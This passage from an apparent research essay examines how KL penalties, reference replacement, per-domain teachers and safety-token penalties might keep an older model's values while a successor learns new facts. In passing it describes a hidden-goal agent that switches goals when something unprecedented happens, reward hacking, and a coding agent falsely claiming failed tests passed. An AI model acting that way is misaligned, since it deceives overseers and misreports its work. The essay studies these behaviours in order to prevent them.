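*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that first learn a task from a fixed set of recordings, then improve by trying the task themselves. In this setting, the agent no longer has the recordings when practice begins, and its performance often collapses in the first few thousand steps. The anchor is the agent as it was before practice.

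The method, also called ANCHOR, subtracts the usual reverse KL penalty and lowers its strength in a straight line:

β_t = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0)

Here t counts practice steps, β₀ is the penalty's starting strength and T is the step at which the penalty disappears. Cho and colleagues chose β₀ between 0.2 and 1 and T between 40,000 and 160,000, depending on the task. Practice lasted 400,000 steps, so the agent spent at least 60% of it with no penalty.

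In the six tasks, a four-legged robot crossed a maze, an arm operated kitchen appliances, or a hand opened a door or turned a pen. Agents trained with ANCHOR began practice with an average success rate of 46% and ended at 96%, while the best competing method ended at 84%. The largest drop in success rate within the first 100,000 steps averaged 12 points for ANCHOR and 37 for that competitor.

Cho and colleagues also compared a fading penalty, a fixed penalty and no penalty on three tasks. Without a penalty, success collapsed early on all three. The fixed penalty reduced the collapse but could leave the agent with a lower final success rate, most clearly in a maze task and a kitchen task. The fading penalty came closest to avoiding both problems.

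A related experiment tested fixed and fading penalties. It penalized the agent for departing from the recorded actions, which the agent could still consult for this purpose, rather than from the old policy. Each cell gives the final success rate, followed by the largest early drop in percentage points.

| Method | Kitchen | Pen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, fixed weight of 1 | 96% / 68 | 97% / 57 |
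| Imitation, weight fading from 1 to 0 | 99% / 69 | 95% / 62 |
| Imitation, fixed weight of 10 | 57% / 22 | 93% / 7 |
| Imitation, weight fading from 10 to 0 | 99% / 11 | 98% / 15 |
| ANCHOR | 100% / 6 | 100% / 14 |

The weak penalty did little to prevent the early drop, whether the penalty faded or stayed fixed. The strong penalty prevented most of the drop, but on the kitchen task the agent reached a high final score only when the penalty faded. On the pen task, keeping the penalty fixed lowered the score by just five points. These are averages of five runs with standard errors of up to ten points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

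In a separate test, Cho and colleagues isolated the anchor's effect by comparing runs with and without the KL penalty under otherwise identical settings. On a second kitchen task, the largest early drop was 57 points without the penalty and 3 points with it. On the door task, where the old policy was poor, the penalty made no clear difference.

The penalty may have delayed some failures rather than prevented them. On that second kitchen task, ANCHOR's largest drop in the main experiment was 3 points over the first 100,000 steps but 22 points over all 400,000. The penalty was still at 37.5% of its starting strength at step 100,000 and reached zero at step 160,000. The 22-point drop has a standard error of 11 points, so it probably happened in only some runs, and the agent recovered to a success rate of 81%. Cho and colleagues emphasize that most failures came early, which is true across the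 six tasks. For values, though, the main concern is a failure that appears as the penalty fades, and reward would not necessarily repair it.

### The regret bound

Cho and colleagues support the schedule with a bound on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy, summed over all training steps. Suppose it trains with the penalty for T₁ steps and without it for T₂ steps. Then

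Regret ≤ T₁ · Δ_off + C · Σ √(δ_t/2) + Reg_base(T₂)

The first term is the reward lost by staying with the old policy. Δ_off is the gap in expected reward between the best policy and the old one, and the agent may lose that much at every penalized step. Over 80,000 such steps, a gap of 0.1 adds 8,000 to the bound, and a gap of 0.6 adds 48,000.

The second term covers the risk of moving away from the old policy during those steps. Here δ_t is the KL divergence the agent may use at step t, and the sum runs over the penalized steps. The constant C depends on how much better or worse than average a single action can be, how strongly a change in actions affects the situations the agent later meets, and how far ahead the agent counts rewards. Because of the square root, quadrupling the divergence only doubles this term.

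The third term is the regret an ordinary learner accumulates once the penalty is gone. The proof assumes a bound on this regret rather than deriving one. Annealing therefore helps only if an agent without the penalty would have lost more in the early steps than the first two terms allow. Cho and colleagues describe the result as an interpretation of why anchoring helps, and they don't claim that it guarantees convergence or identifies the best schedule.

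The bound is of limited use for values because it measures the old policy only by reward, so it ignores good dispositions that earn none. It also assumes that small changes in policy cause proportionally small changes in the situations the agent meets. It therefore doesn't cover cases where changing the agent's behavior in a situation the old policy almost never reached has large consequences later. One such case is Cohen and colleagues' agent, which behaves normally until something unprecedented happens and then pursues another goal.

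The reason for anchoring in these experiments was also temporary. During practice, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. It learned from the recordings, so its estimates may be badly wrong for unfamiliar actions. The penalty keeps the agent near familiar actions while the critic learns from new experience, after which the agent needs less protection. But a reward that favors complying with a stalking request is just as wrong at the end of training as at the beginning.

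### When the old policy is poor

To see when anchoring helps, Cho and colleagues started practice from old policies of different quality on the pen task and a kitchen task. The penalty greatly reduced the early collapse when the old policy was good, but made less difference when it was poor, since there was little success to lose. In either case, the final success rate was at least comparable to the rate without the penalty. Each result comes from three runs.

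On two further tasks the old policy almost never succeeded, so the researchers set the starting penalty to zero. On one task, the agent then learned about as well as agents trained with the best competing methods. On the other, no method made progress. In a larger maze, the researchers instead let the penalty fade over all 400,000 steps, but the agent still ended below its starting level. Keeping both the penalty and the full caution inherited from the recordings fixed raised average success during practice but didn't significantly improve the final result, because a penalty can keep an agent near its existing behavior but doesn't help it find a route through a maze.

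A developer with an older language model would have to judge its skill and its values separately, because it may be poor at mathematics and still have values worth keeping. A rule that shortens the penalty when the anchor scores badly would discard such a model early, and an anchor that is a generation old is likely to be much less skilled than the new model. These experiments cannot show what would happen to the older model's values, because the robots' old policies had only skill to preserve.

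### Language models: a smaller beta or a newer reference

Ackermann and colleagues tested a falling penalty strength on a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they trained with a reward model to summarize Reddit posts. They used a larger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true quality of the summaries, and trained the smaller reward model on its preferences. In round i of training, they set the penalty strength to β/i, so it fell to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its starting value.

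This schedule did notably better than a fixed beta, but replacing the reference model with the current model every 200 steps, while keeping beta the same, did better than both. On the summarization task, replacement raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary from 62.2% with a fixed penalty to 78.1%. It also helped in two of three other models and did about as well as a fixed penalty in the third. On general instruction following, replacement was slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and slightly worse for two.

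The comparison is interesting because, in theory, the falling beta and the replaced reference should lead to the same place. If a round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β). The next round starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for the *original* anchor with a penalty strength of β/k. Replacing the reference therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the old model, even though β stays the same. In the earlier example of the new head of government, the new name has a probability of 0.3% after one round with β = 1, but after seven rounds it is slightly more likely than the old name, and compliance with the stalking request is likewise slightly more likely than refusal.

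Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed beta of 0.06 with replacing the reference model at a beta of 0.3, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. At that point, the training reward was similar for both, but the gold model's score was much higher with replacement. They argue that replacement lets the model settle in regions where small changes barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. Lowering beta while keeping the original reference does not hold the model near such a region once it has found one. Whether or not this explanation is right, the result shows that two methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce models that differ in ways the training reward doesn't measure.

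Replacing the reference gives up the old model, however, and one result from the robot experiments suggests that this can make early drops in performance larger. Cho and colleagues adapted a method whose reference slowly follows the current policy, and gave it the same starting penalty and rate of decline as ANCHOR, which keeps its reference fixed. The two were about equal in a maze task, but on the pen task the largest early drop was 46 points with the moving reference and 14 with the fixed one.

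Long training runs add a practical reason to replace the anchor model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept the KL penalty because it helped keep the model's answers varied and training stable. But they observed that, even with a beta of only 0.0001, the KL term "may increasingly dominate the loss" as training proceeds, making updates smaller.

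They responded by resetting the reference to a recent copy of the model whenever scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. In one case, scores on programming-contest problems fell sharply as the first run continued, and a reset restored progress. The final model scored about 15 points higher on mathematics and 14 points higher on coding than the starting model. It is unclear how much of this gain came from changing the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of recent updates, and some resets came with new data or settings.

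Ackermann and colleagues tried using a smaller beta from the start and lowering it on a schedule. Neither worked as well as replacing the anchor model, which suggests that an overly large KL term was not the whole problem. But their training runs were much shorter than NVIDIA's and used a learned reward model, so the KL term may still have been the main obstacle in NVIDIA's case.

### The final beta determines the optimum

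The ideal policy depends on the anchor, the reward and the current value of beta, but not on earlier values. So if training converges, the final value of beta is the only one that affects the result. Lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 leads to the same optimum as fixing it at 0.1, where the new name and compliance with the stalking request each have a probability of 96%. If beta ends at zero, the anchor has no lasting effect.

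The schedule does affect the order in which changes appear. Suppose beta falls linearly from 1 to 0, and the model stays at the optimum as beta changes. Halfway through, the new name has a probability of 0.7%. It reaches 50% when the schedule is 86% complete and 96% when it is 90% complete. Compliance with the stalking request follows the same curve. The new 40-token solution reaches 50% only when the schedule is 99% complete.

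This order is awkward for a developer because the model learns to help the stalker before it can write the solution. Stopping the schedule partway does not help, because a weakening penalty first allows changes that are only moderately unlikely under the anchor, whether or not they are harmful.

Some schedules lower beta to a small floor value and hold it there until training ends. The optimum is then the same as if that value had been used throughout. With a floor as low as NVIDIA's 0.0001 and rewards on the scale of the worked example, a reward advantage of less than a thousandth of a unit is enough to offset the anchor's odds of 999 to 1 against a response. Such a floor may help keep training stable, but it offers almost no protection against a change of values that the reward favors.

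A floor on beta does matter when responses earn equal reward, because any beta above zero keeps their relative odds the same as in the anchor. The floor therefore continues to protect dispositions that the reward doesn't measure, but it protects outdated facts as well. Without a penalty, neither is protected, so choosing between a floor and zero partly means choosing between keeping outdated facts and risking the loss of those dispositions.

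Cho and colleagues used a floor for a different penalty, one that makes the critic cautious about unfamiliar actions. In the kitchen tasks, they cut its weight from 5 to 1 when practice began and held it there. Keeping the full weight gave the lowest final success on one of these tasks, and removing the penalty caused a larger early collapse. These results support using a floor to keep training stable. The main experiments did not test a lasting pull toward an old model, because their KL penalty always ended at zero.

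### What the route might preserve

Real training rarely reaches the ideal optimum, so a strong penalty early in training may still affect the final model. This effect seems most likely to last when responses tie in reward. As beta approaches zero, the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses but keeps the anchor's relative probabilities among them. Once the penalty is gone, the reward gives no incentive to change those probabilities. A polite manner could therefore survive if it doesn't affect the reward, but nothing would restore it if training on other prompts disturbed the weights that produce it.

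Because of the same inertia, annealing the penalty can't restore unrewarded knowledge that the strong early penalty has erased. For example, when the reward scores only politeness, the early penalty can pull the model back to naming the old head of government, and removing the penalty later doesn't bring back the new name. Annealing can still make room for new learning that the reward supports.

A second possibility is that the model never tries the unwanted response. In this kind of training, the reward can strengthen a response only after the model has produced it. If the model complies with a stalking request once in a thousand times, and training samples eight responses per prompt, at least one of the eight will comply less than 1% of the time. Where such prompts are rare, training could end before the reward has much effect. This protection disappears with longer training or more such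 prompts. The same limit applies to useful new responses, since a model will essentially never produce a solution that has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

The game-playing agents give clear evidence that an early teacher can have lasting effects. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiments, the students on fading schedules and the network without a teacher all ended with reward as their only goal, but the best students scored about nine points higher than that network. In one maze task, an agent had to remember the layout after returning to a random starting point. The agent trained without teachers never learned to do this, but the one taught by a specialist did, even though the loss compared only actions and did not constrain its memory. Because remembering the maze earned reward throughout, the experiment shows that a student can keep a rewarded habit after the teacher's weight has faded, but not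 whether it would keep a habit that reduced its reward.

None of these four studies measured whether a model kept a disposition. Schmitt and colleagues measured game scores, and Cho and colleagues measured success at robot tasks. Liu and colleagues used benchmarks for reasoning and following formatting instructions. Ackermann and colleagues measured the quality of summaries and answers, and accuracy in mathematics. They also looked for reward hacking, but didn't test whether the model's refusals or honesty still matched the original model's.

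The closest evidence on dispositions is the earlier fine-tuning experiment by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in which misbehavior spread soon after they removed the KL term and continued training. They removed the term abruptly, so the experiment doesn't show whether annealing would have the same effect. It does suggest measuring refusals after prolonged training at zero penalty, because a test run as soon as the penalty reaches zero could miss changes that have only begun.

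## Applying the penalty only where values are at stake

Annealing weakens the penalty on every prompt, so the model becomes more likely to comply with the stalking request as well as to give the new name. A developer could instead keep the penalty strong for requests that test the model's values and drop it for mathematics and current events. Ideally, this avoids the trade-off, because the penalty still discourages compliance with the stalking request but not the new name or the 40-token solution.

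Moya and colleagues showed that the anchor and the reward alone cannot separate good changes from bad ones. Sorting prompts by whether values are at stake adds the missing information. But someone has to do the sorting, and the same network answers both kinds of prompt, so training on one kind can change its answers to the other. Researchers have tried choosing where to apply the penalty by whole domain, such as mathematics or safety, and by single token within an answer.

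### A different penalty for each domain

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes domain-specific penalties in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of its open models. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model answers each question several times. The advantage A of an answer is its reward minus the average reward of the group. Training then maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the answers and over the tokens in each answer:

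min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly earlier copy that wrote the answer. The clip function removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band, which limits the size of each step. The last term is the penalty toward the reference model, computed token by token. Since β multiplies a separate term for each answer, a developer can set β to one value for mathematics questions and another for conversations.

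DeepSeek's researchers write that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that some, such as mathematics, can do better with a weak penalty or none. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how much any domain gained. Their observation agrees with the reports from laboratories that dropped the penalty for mathematics, but it concerns only performance. A developer who wants to preserve values also needs to know whether the model's dispositions stayed the same in the domains with a strong penalty while changing in the others.

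The same report corrects a fault in how training estimates the penalty, which matters for outdated facts. Suppose the new model gives the old head of government's name a probability of 0.0001 and the anchor gives it 0.999. If the new model produces the old name during training, the earlier estimator pushes that name's log-probability up with a weight of about 10,000, while the corrected one uses a weight of about 9. Averaged over many samples, the earlier estimator has the same effect as the forward KL divergence, which makes it hard for the new model to drop any answer the anchor would give. DeepSeek's researchers made the correction because the large weights produced noisy updates and unstable training.

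Even if every prompt is sorted correctly, removing the penalty from technical prompts may leave the model's values less protected. In Kaczér and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a penalty on the customer's examples also protected answers to unrelated questions. A penalty on mathematics prompts could protect refusals in the same way, and a developer who removes it would lose that protection. Training all the domains together should help, because the penalized prompts keep recurring and can correct some of the drift. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers combined reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single stage for a related reason, to avoid the forgetting that successive stages cause.

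Values are also at stake in technical domains. A coding agent whose tests have failed can admit it or claim that they passed. If the reward comes from an imperfect checker, the false claim may score higher, and a developer who has exempted all code from the penalty has nothing to counteract that incentive.

### A separate teacher for each domain

DeepSeek went further in its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training process much like the previous one, except that on-policy distillation replaces the combined reinforcement-learning stage. In this method, a student model generates its own answers, and a teacher model scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. The student learns to produce what the teacher would have produced at that point. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for separate domains, then used them as teachers for one general model. *A Formula-Driven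 Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts more than ten teachers in that model's training.

In distillation, the penalty becomes the whole training objective, because the student is trained to reduce its divergence from the teacher. A developer can also choose a different teacher for each domain. An older, trusted model could in principle teach the student to answer requests like the stalking request, while a new specialist teaches it mathematics.

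Xiaomi's developers came close to this arrangement. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes separate teachers for searching, coding, using tools, mathematics, general reasoning and safety alignment. For each prompt, they trained the student to minimize the reverse KL divergence from the teacher for that prompt's domain. They then compared the student before and after distillation with the best teacher available for each benchmark. The table shows six of their twelve comparisons.

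| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | the student itself | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | the student itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | the student itself | 86.2 |

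The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks, so one model can absorb several specialists' skills at once. But Xiaomi's claim that the method keeps the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is too strong, given the web search result. The drop in creative writing is more relevant here. On five benchmarks, no teacher beat the student's existing score, so the aim there was to preserve that score. Creative writing fell the most of the five, and it depends more on style than the other four do.

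The comparison includes no safety benchmark, although one of the teachers was a safety specialist. It therefore doesn't show whether the student kept that teacher's refusals as well as the other teachers' mathematical skill.

*GLM-5* (2026) uses older versions of the student as teachers. The developers trained the model in several stages, found that later stages eroded skills from earlier ones, and added a final distillation stage to recover them. In that stage, the final model from each earlier stage scores the student's answers to prompts from its own training set, so each teacher acts as an anchor only on material it was good at. However, these teachers were used to recover skills, and they are only one or a few training stages old, so their knowledge is nearly as recent as the student's. An anchor from a previous generation would bring outdated facts into whichever domain it taught.

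Adding a teacher for values would take little extra computation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup with twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. The setup kept one teacher on the graphics processors at a time and swapped in the others from ordinary memory. Because each prompt goes to only one teacher, the work of scoring answers does not grow with the number of teachers.

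That efficiency depends on each prompt having only one domain. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a smaller system with four specialist teachers, also assigns each prompt to one category, so a teacher never scores an answer outside its own. If a user asks for code to track an ex-partner's phone, the prompt goes to either the coding teacher or the safety teacher, not both. The survey of distillation methods says developers have to decide which teacher to use, how much weight to give it and how to handle conflicts between domains. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) addresses those conflicts, in which an update that brings the student closer to one teacher moves it away from another. Routing each prompt correctly doesn't prevent them, because all the updates change the same student weights.

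### Penalizing only safety-related tokens

Selecting by token is much finer-grained. A single answer can contain both new facts and a refusal, so a method that penalized only the refusal tokens would leave the model free to learn the facts.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tried to find those tokens by comparing two versions of a model, one before and one after its developers trained it to be safe. The safe version answered harmful questions, and both versions then predicted each successive token of its answers. For every token v in the vocabulary, the researchers computed

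d(v) = average of [p_safe(v) − p_base(v)]

over all the questions and positions. A high score means that safety training made the token more likely when the model faced a harmful question. The ten highest-scoring tokens were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

Their method, called PACT, keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

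L = L_CE + λ · Σ q(v) · ln(q(v)/p_new(v))

The sum runs over the 50 tokens. The target q(v) is proportional to d(v) multiplied by the token's probability under the anchor, which is the safe model before fine-tuning, so the tokens most closely tied to safety get the most weight. PACT selects words wherever they appear in a text, so it also penalizes changes to "I" or "or" in the middle of a mathematics solution. In practice, the penalty stayed small on ordinary task examples and grew large on harmful ones.

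Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks with 5,000 examples each, 500 of them harmful. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the task, followed by the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench test set that the model answered harmfully. "Constrained SFT" is an earlier method that also limits how far the model departs from the original.

| Method | School mathematics | Movie-review sentiment | News topics |
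|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 / 7.0 | 87.2 / 7.0 | 83.2 / 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning, no defence | 81.7 / 94.5 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 89.9 / 95.0 |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0 / 80.0 | 92.3 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 / 29.5 | 92.8 / 20.5 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

PACT kept nearly all the learning on mathematics, which the earlier method had blocked entirely, but the model still gave harmful answers two to four times as often as before fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT reduced that rate to zero with no loss of accuracy. When the researchers left out the harmful examples, PACT lowered accuracy on news topics from 90.9% to 88.6% and the rate of harmful answers from 8.0% to 6.0%, which is a poor trade-off for a developer whose data are clean.

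These results seem to support selecting tokens, but PACT has several parts. Wang and colleagues also added these parts one at a time on the news task.

| Version of the penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Safety tokens, weighted by d(v) | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Anchor's predictions mixed with predictions made without the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
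| That mixing reduced later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens reduced harmful answers by only four points, though it did somewhat better on two other safety tests. Wang and colleagues got the largest improvement, 41 points, by blending in predictions the anchor made from the answer so far, without the request. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the anchor normally predicts each token from both the request and the answer so far. A good predictor will predict more of the same, so the anchor stops favoring a refusal. Cohen and colleagues' student model made the same kind of prediction when it learned to predict more silence from a silent teacher.

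The accuracy results also don't support applying the penalty selectively. A penalty on the whole vocabulary should interfere most with learning the task, yet that version had the highest accuracy. The model started at 83% accuracy on sorting news by topic, so the task may have been too easy to show the interference. A task like OpSwap, where a full penalty blocked all learning, would be a better test.

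### Localized distillation from a model that refuses everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that restricting a penalty can protect skills. The method is meant to make models safer, rather than keep them safe through later training. The teacher is a copy of the student with a fixed vector, associated with refusal, added to its internal activations. This copy refuses harmful and harmless requests alike. It is a useful stand-in for an outdated anchor because it has one disposition worth learning and much other behavior that the student should ignore.

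The method, SafeSteer, finds its tokens by a vote. The teacher refuses 160 harmless instructions, and at each position in these refusals the tokens whose probability has risen most, compared with the unmodified model, get a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the set S. The student then answers 100 harmful prompts and minimizes

Σ p_student(v) · ln(p_student(v)/p_teacher(v))

over the tokens in S alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful answers on seven safety tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score on five capability tests went from 68.9 to 69.2. On Llama-3-8B the safety gain was negligible, from 3.8% to 3.5%.

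Li and colleagues also ran the distillation with the whole vocabulary. The table gives the average of one mathematics score and one coding score.

| Model | Before training | 50 safety tokens | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6 | 44.9 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.2 |

Restricting the tokens avoided most of the loss on the two Llama models but made little difference on the two Qwen models. The models may still have learned some of the teacher's unwanted behavior. After training with SafeSteer, all four scored 0.9 to 2 points lower on following ordinary instructions, as would be expected if they had learned to refuse a few harmless requests.

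The version above uses the safety tokens' actual probabilities. When the researchers rescaled these 50 probabilities to sum to 1, harmful answers on Qwen2.5-7B fell further, to 0.2%, but the capability average dropped by three points. Li and colleagues explain that after rescaling, the loss no longer depends on the safety tokens' total probability, so training can raise the probabilities of all of them. This lowers the probabilities of other tokens in the vocabulary, because a model's probabilities have to sum to 1.

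### Random tokens also preserved safety

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, used an even smaller set. They penalized changes in the logits of common refusal words ("I", "cannot" and "can't"). Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The penalty is the squared difference between each word's logit before and after fine-tuning, summed over the positions in the text.

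After fine-tuning on harmless instruction-following data, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers on 23.7% or 31.7% of test prompts, depending on how many weights the researchers trained. A penalty on the single word "I" reduced these rates to 2.9% and 0.0%. In a separate measurement of how much the penalty interfered with learning the task, a penalty strength of 2 raised the loss on held-out examples only from 0.79 to 0.81.

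Bach and Tran then repeated the experiment with randomly chosen tokens and found that these also made the model safer. They suggest that preserving any token-level information from the original model may help preserve its safety, but say the mechanism remains uncertain.

One plausible mechanism is that holding one logit steady at every position restrains the internal numbers from which the model computes every logit, and so restrains the other logits too. The penalty would then work as a weak version of the ordinary penalty on everything. Another of Bach and Tran's results fits this account. When they trained models on commonsense questions, plain fine-tuning became unstable in the larger of their setups and reached an average accuracy of only 51% to 55%, compared with 68% to 71% with the penalty on refusal words. The word "cannot" has no special connection to commonsense reasoning, so the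 penalty was probably stabilizing the whole network.

Two other experiments seem at first to contradict the random-token finding. Wang and colleagues raised the scores of their 50 safety tokens while an untuned model was writing, which cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising 50 random tokens left the rate at 35.0%. But that test changed only the output and left the network alone, so it says nothing about a penalty that works by holding the network still. (It's also unsurprising that a model refuses more when "cannot" becomes more likely everywhere.)

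Li and colleagues found that a badly chosen token set can make a model much less safe. When they used the unmodified Llama-3-8B to write the texts for the vote, most of the tokens chosen were paragraph breaks. Training on that set taught the model to insert empty lines where it should have refused, and its failure rate on one safety test rose from 1% to 75%. But SafeSteer pulls the student toward a teacher that behaves differently, so the tokens determine what the student learns, whereas Bach and Tran's penalty pulls a model toward an earlier version of itself, and almost any token may work there. An older anchor combines the two situations because it is an earlier relative of the successor but behaves differently in many ways.

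If a penalty on a few tokens holds the whole network in place, it may also make new knowledge harder to learn. The small increase in loss is evidence against this, but general instruction-following examples probably contain little that contradicts the original model. None of these three studies taught a model facts from after its anchor's knowledge cutoff. Researchers could test whether the penalty has this effect by teaching a model a few thousand changed facts, once with a penalty on refusal words and once with a penalty on random words, and comparing the facts learned and the refusals kept.

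The rule for choosing tokens can also work against new knowledge. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, select the tokens on which the model is most uncertain or has already moved furthest from the reference model. They leave these tokens out of the imitation loss and tie them to the reference instead. Trained this way on 3,000 mathematics examples, Qwen3-4B averaged 41.7% on four competitions, compared with 41.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the model had 32 attempts at each problem, the scores were 68.4% and 63.3%. The rule suits a task where the base model already has the relevant skill. For a changed fact, it would tie the new name to the anchor, although that is where the successor has to move furthest away.

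### A medicine whose safety advice has changed

Every method so far assumes that a prompt or a token concerns either values or facts. Suppose that after the anchor's knowledge cutoff, regulators warn against taking a common painkiller during pregnancy, and a pregnant user asks the successor whether she can take it.

If the developer treats the question as value-laden because it concerns someone's health, the penalty applies. If the anchor is as confident in the old reassurance as it was in the old head of government, a beta of 1 limits the probability of the correct warning to 0.3%, as it did for the new name. If the developer treats the question as factual, the successor learns the warning, but nothing protects the rest of the anchor's conduct, such as asking what else the user is taking, admitting uncertainty, or telling her when to see a doctor urgently. A reward model trained on users'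 preferences might well favor a shorter, more confident answer.

Applying the penalty only to selected tokens doesn't solve this problem. The old answer is "you can take it" and the new one is "you cannot", and both "can" and "cannot" are among the ten tokens that Wang and colleagues found most closely tied to safety. SafeSteer's list has the same problem. When Li and colleagues looked only at the first token of each refusal, the vote produced openings such as "Sorry". With the first seven tokens, it produced words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", which they regard as a deeper kind of safety. But what is illegal depends on current law, and whether a drug is harmful depends on current evidence. A model that keeps the anchor's use of these words also keeps some of the anchor's outdated information.

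A developer could divide the answer by hand, applying the penalty to the surrounding advice but not to the claim about the painkiller. This would work for the answer's general courtesy but less well for its degree of caution, because the right amount of caution depends on the claim. An anchor that treats the drug as harmless will have no basis for recommending a doctor.

### Errors in sorting

A developer with a large training set would need a classifier to sort the prompts. Suppose the set contains 10,000 value-laden prompts and 100,000 technical ones, and the classifier misses 5% of the first group and wrongly flags 1% of the second.

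| Policy | Value-laden prompts without protection | Technical prompts tied to old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty on everything | 0 | 100,000 |
| No penalty | 10,000 | 0 |
| Penalty on flagged prompts only | 500 | 1,000 |

The classifier gets far closer to the goal than either uniform policy, but it can't remove both kinds of error. A lower threshold for flagging prompts leaves fewer value-related prompts unprotected but ties more technical prompts to old answers. Because technical prompts are ten times as common, even a small rise in their error rate affects many prompts.

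Five hundred unprotected prompts could have a disproportionate effect. Wang and colleagues found that 500 harmful examples among 5,000 raised harmful answers from 7% to about 95%, and in the news task half as many had nearly the same effect. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because 500 prompts are less than 0.5% of this training set and an unprotected prompt does damage only if the reward favors a bad answer. But the finding does show that a minority of examples can change a model's behavior far beyond those examples.

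The classifier will also rarely mistake an integral for an ethical question, so most of its errors will be on prompts that involve both factual knowledge and values, such as questions about medicines, laws, weapons or financial advice. Outdated or careless answers on these subjects can do real harm.

Testing the classifier on typical prompts would therefore make it look better than it is. A developer would need a separate test set of mixed prompts, scored on both whether the facts are current and how the model behaves. Alternatively, the developer could sort prompts by whether the old model's answer is still right. A person can often check this, and it avoids having to decide what counts as a value.

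### Whether facts and values come apart

Mixed prompts may be hard to classify because some concepts combine fact and value, and a better classifier would not fix that. The best-known argument for this overlap is in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Putnam pointed to words such as "cruel", which philosophers call thick ethical concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. A historian who calls a ruler cruel both reports how the ruler behaved and condemns it.

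Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, replied that one can split such a word into a neutral description and an attitude. "Cruel" would mean roughly "causing deep suffering", plus disapproval. Putnam answered that the neutral description does not pick out the right cases. A surgeon working before anesthesia caused terrible suffering without being cruel, and a person can be cruel without causing obvious pain. One has to understand the evaluation to know which acts the word covers. He also argued that science depends on values of its own, since researchers choose between theories partly by judging which are simple, coherent or plausible.

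"Safe", applied to a medicine, is a thick concept in this sense. Regulators estimate how often a drug causes harm and judge how much harm is acceptable for the benefit. When their advice changes, the estimate, the judgment, or both may have changed. If Putnam is right, no labeling scheme can fully separate the outdated part of the anchor's answer from the part that expresses its values. People could still do the labeling, but they would have to use their own values, so the labels would add a second set of values to the anchor's.

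A rough boundary between ethical judgments and other kinds may be enough for training. Putnam rejected only a sharp and universal dichotomy, and accepted that the distinction is useful for some purposes. A proof in number theory and a request for help with stalking are far apart, whatever the right account of "cruel" may be, and a domain-specific penalty helps in both cases.

The reply is convincing for prompts like these, and it justifies lifting the penalty on pure mathematics if the developer keeps testing refusals. It is weaker for mixed prompts, such as the question about the painkiller. A developer could put those in a third category and ask experts to write answers that combine current facts with the conduct the developer wants. If 2% of the 110,000 prompts were mixed, experts would have to write 2,200 answers and revise some of them whenever the official advice changed.

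## Using the older version as teacher after new documents are learned

A developer can avoid much of the sorting by doing the two kinds of training one after the other. The new model first learns the new material with no penalty. The older version then serves as a teacher, correcting the new model's behavior on ordinary chat prompts unrelated to that material. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, reports an experiment of this kind.

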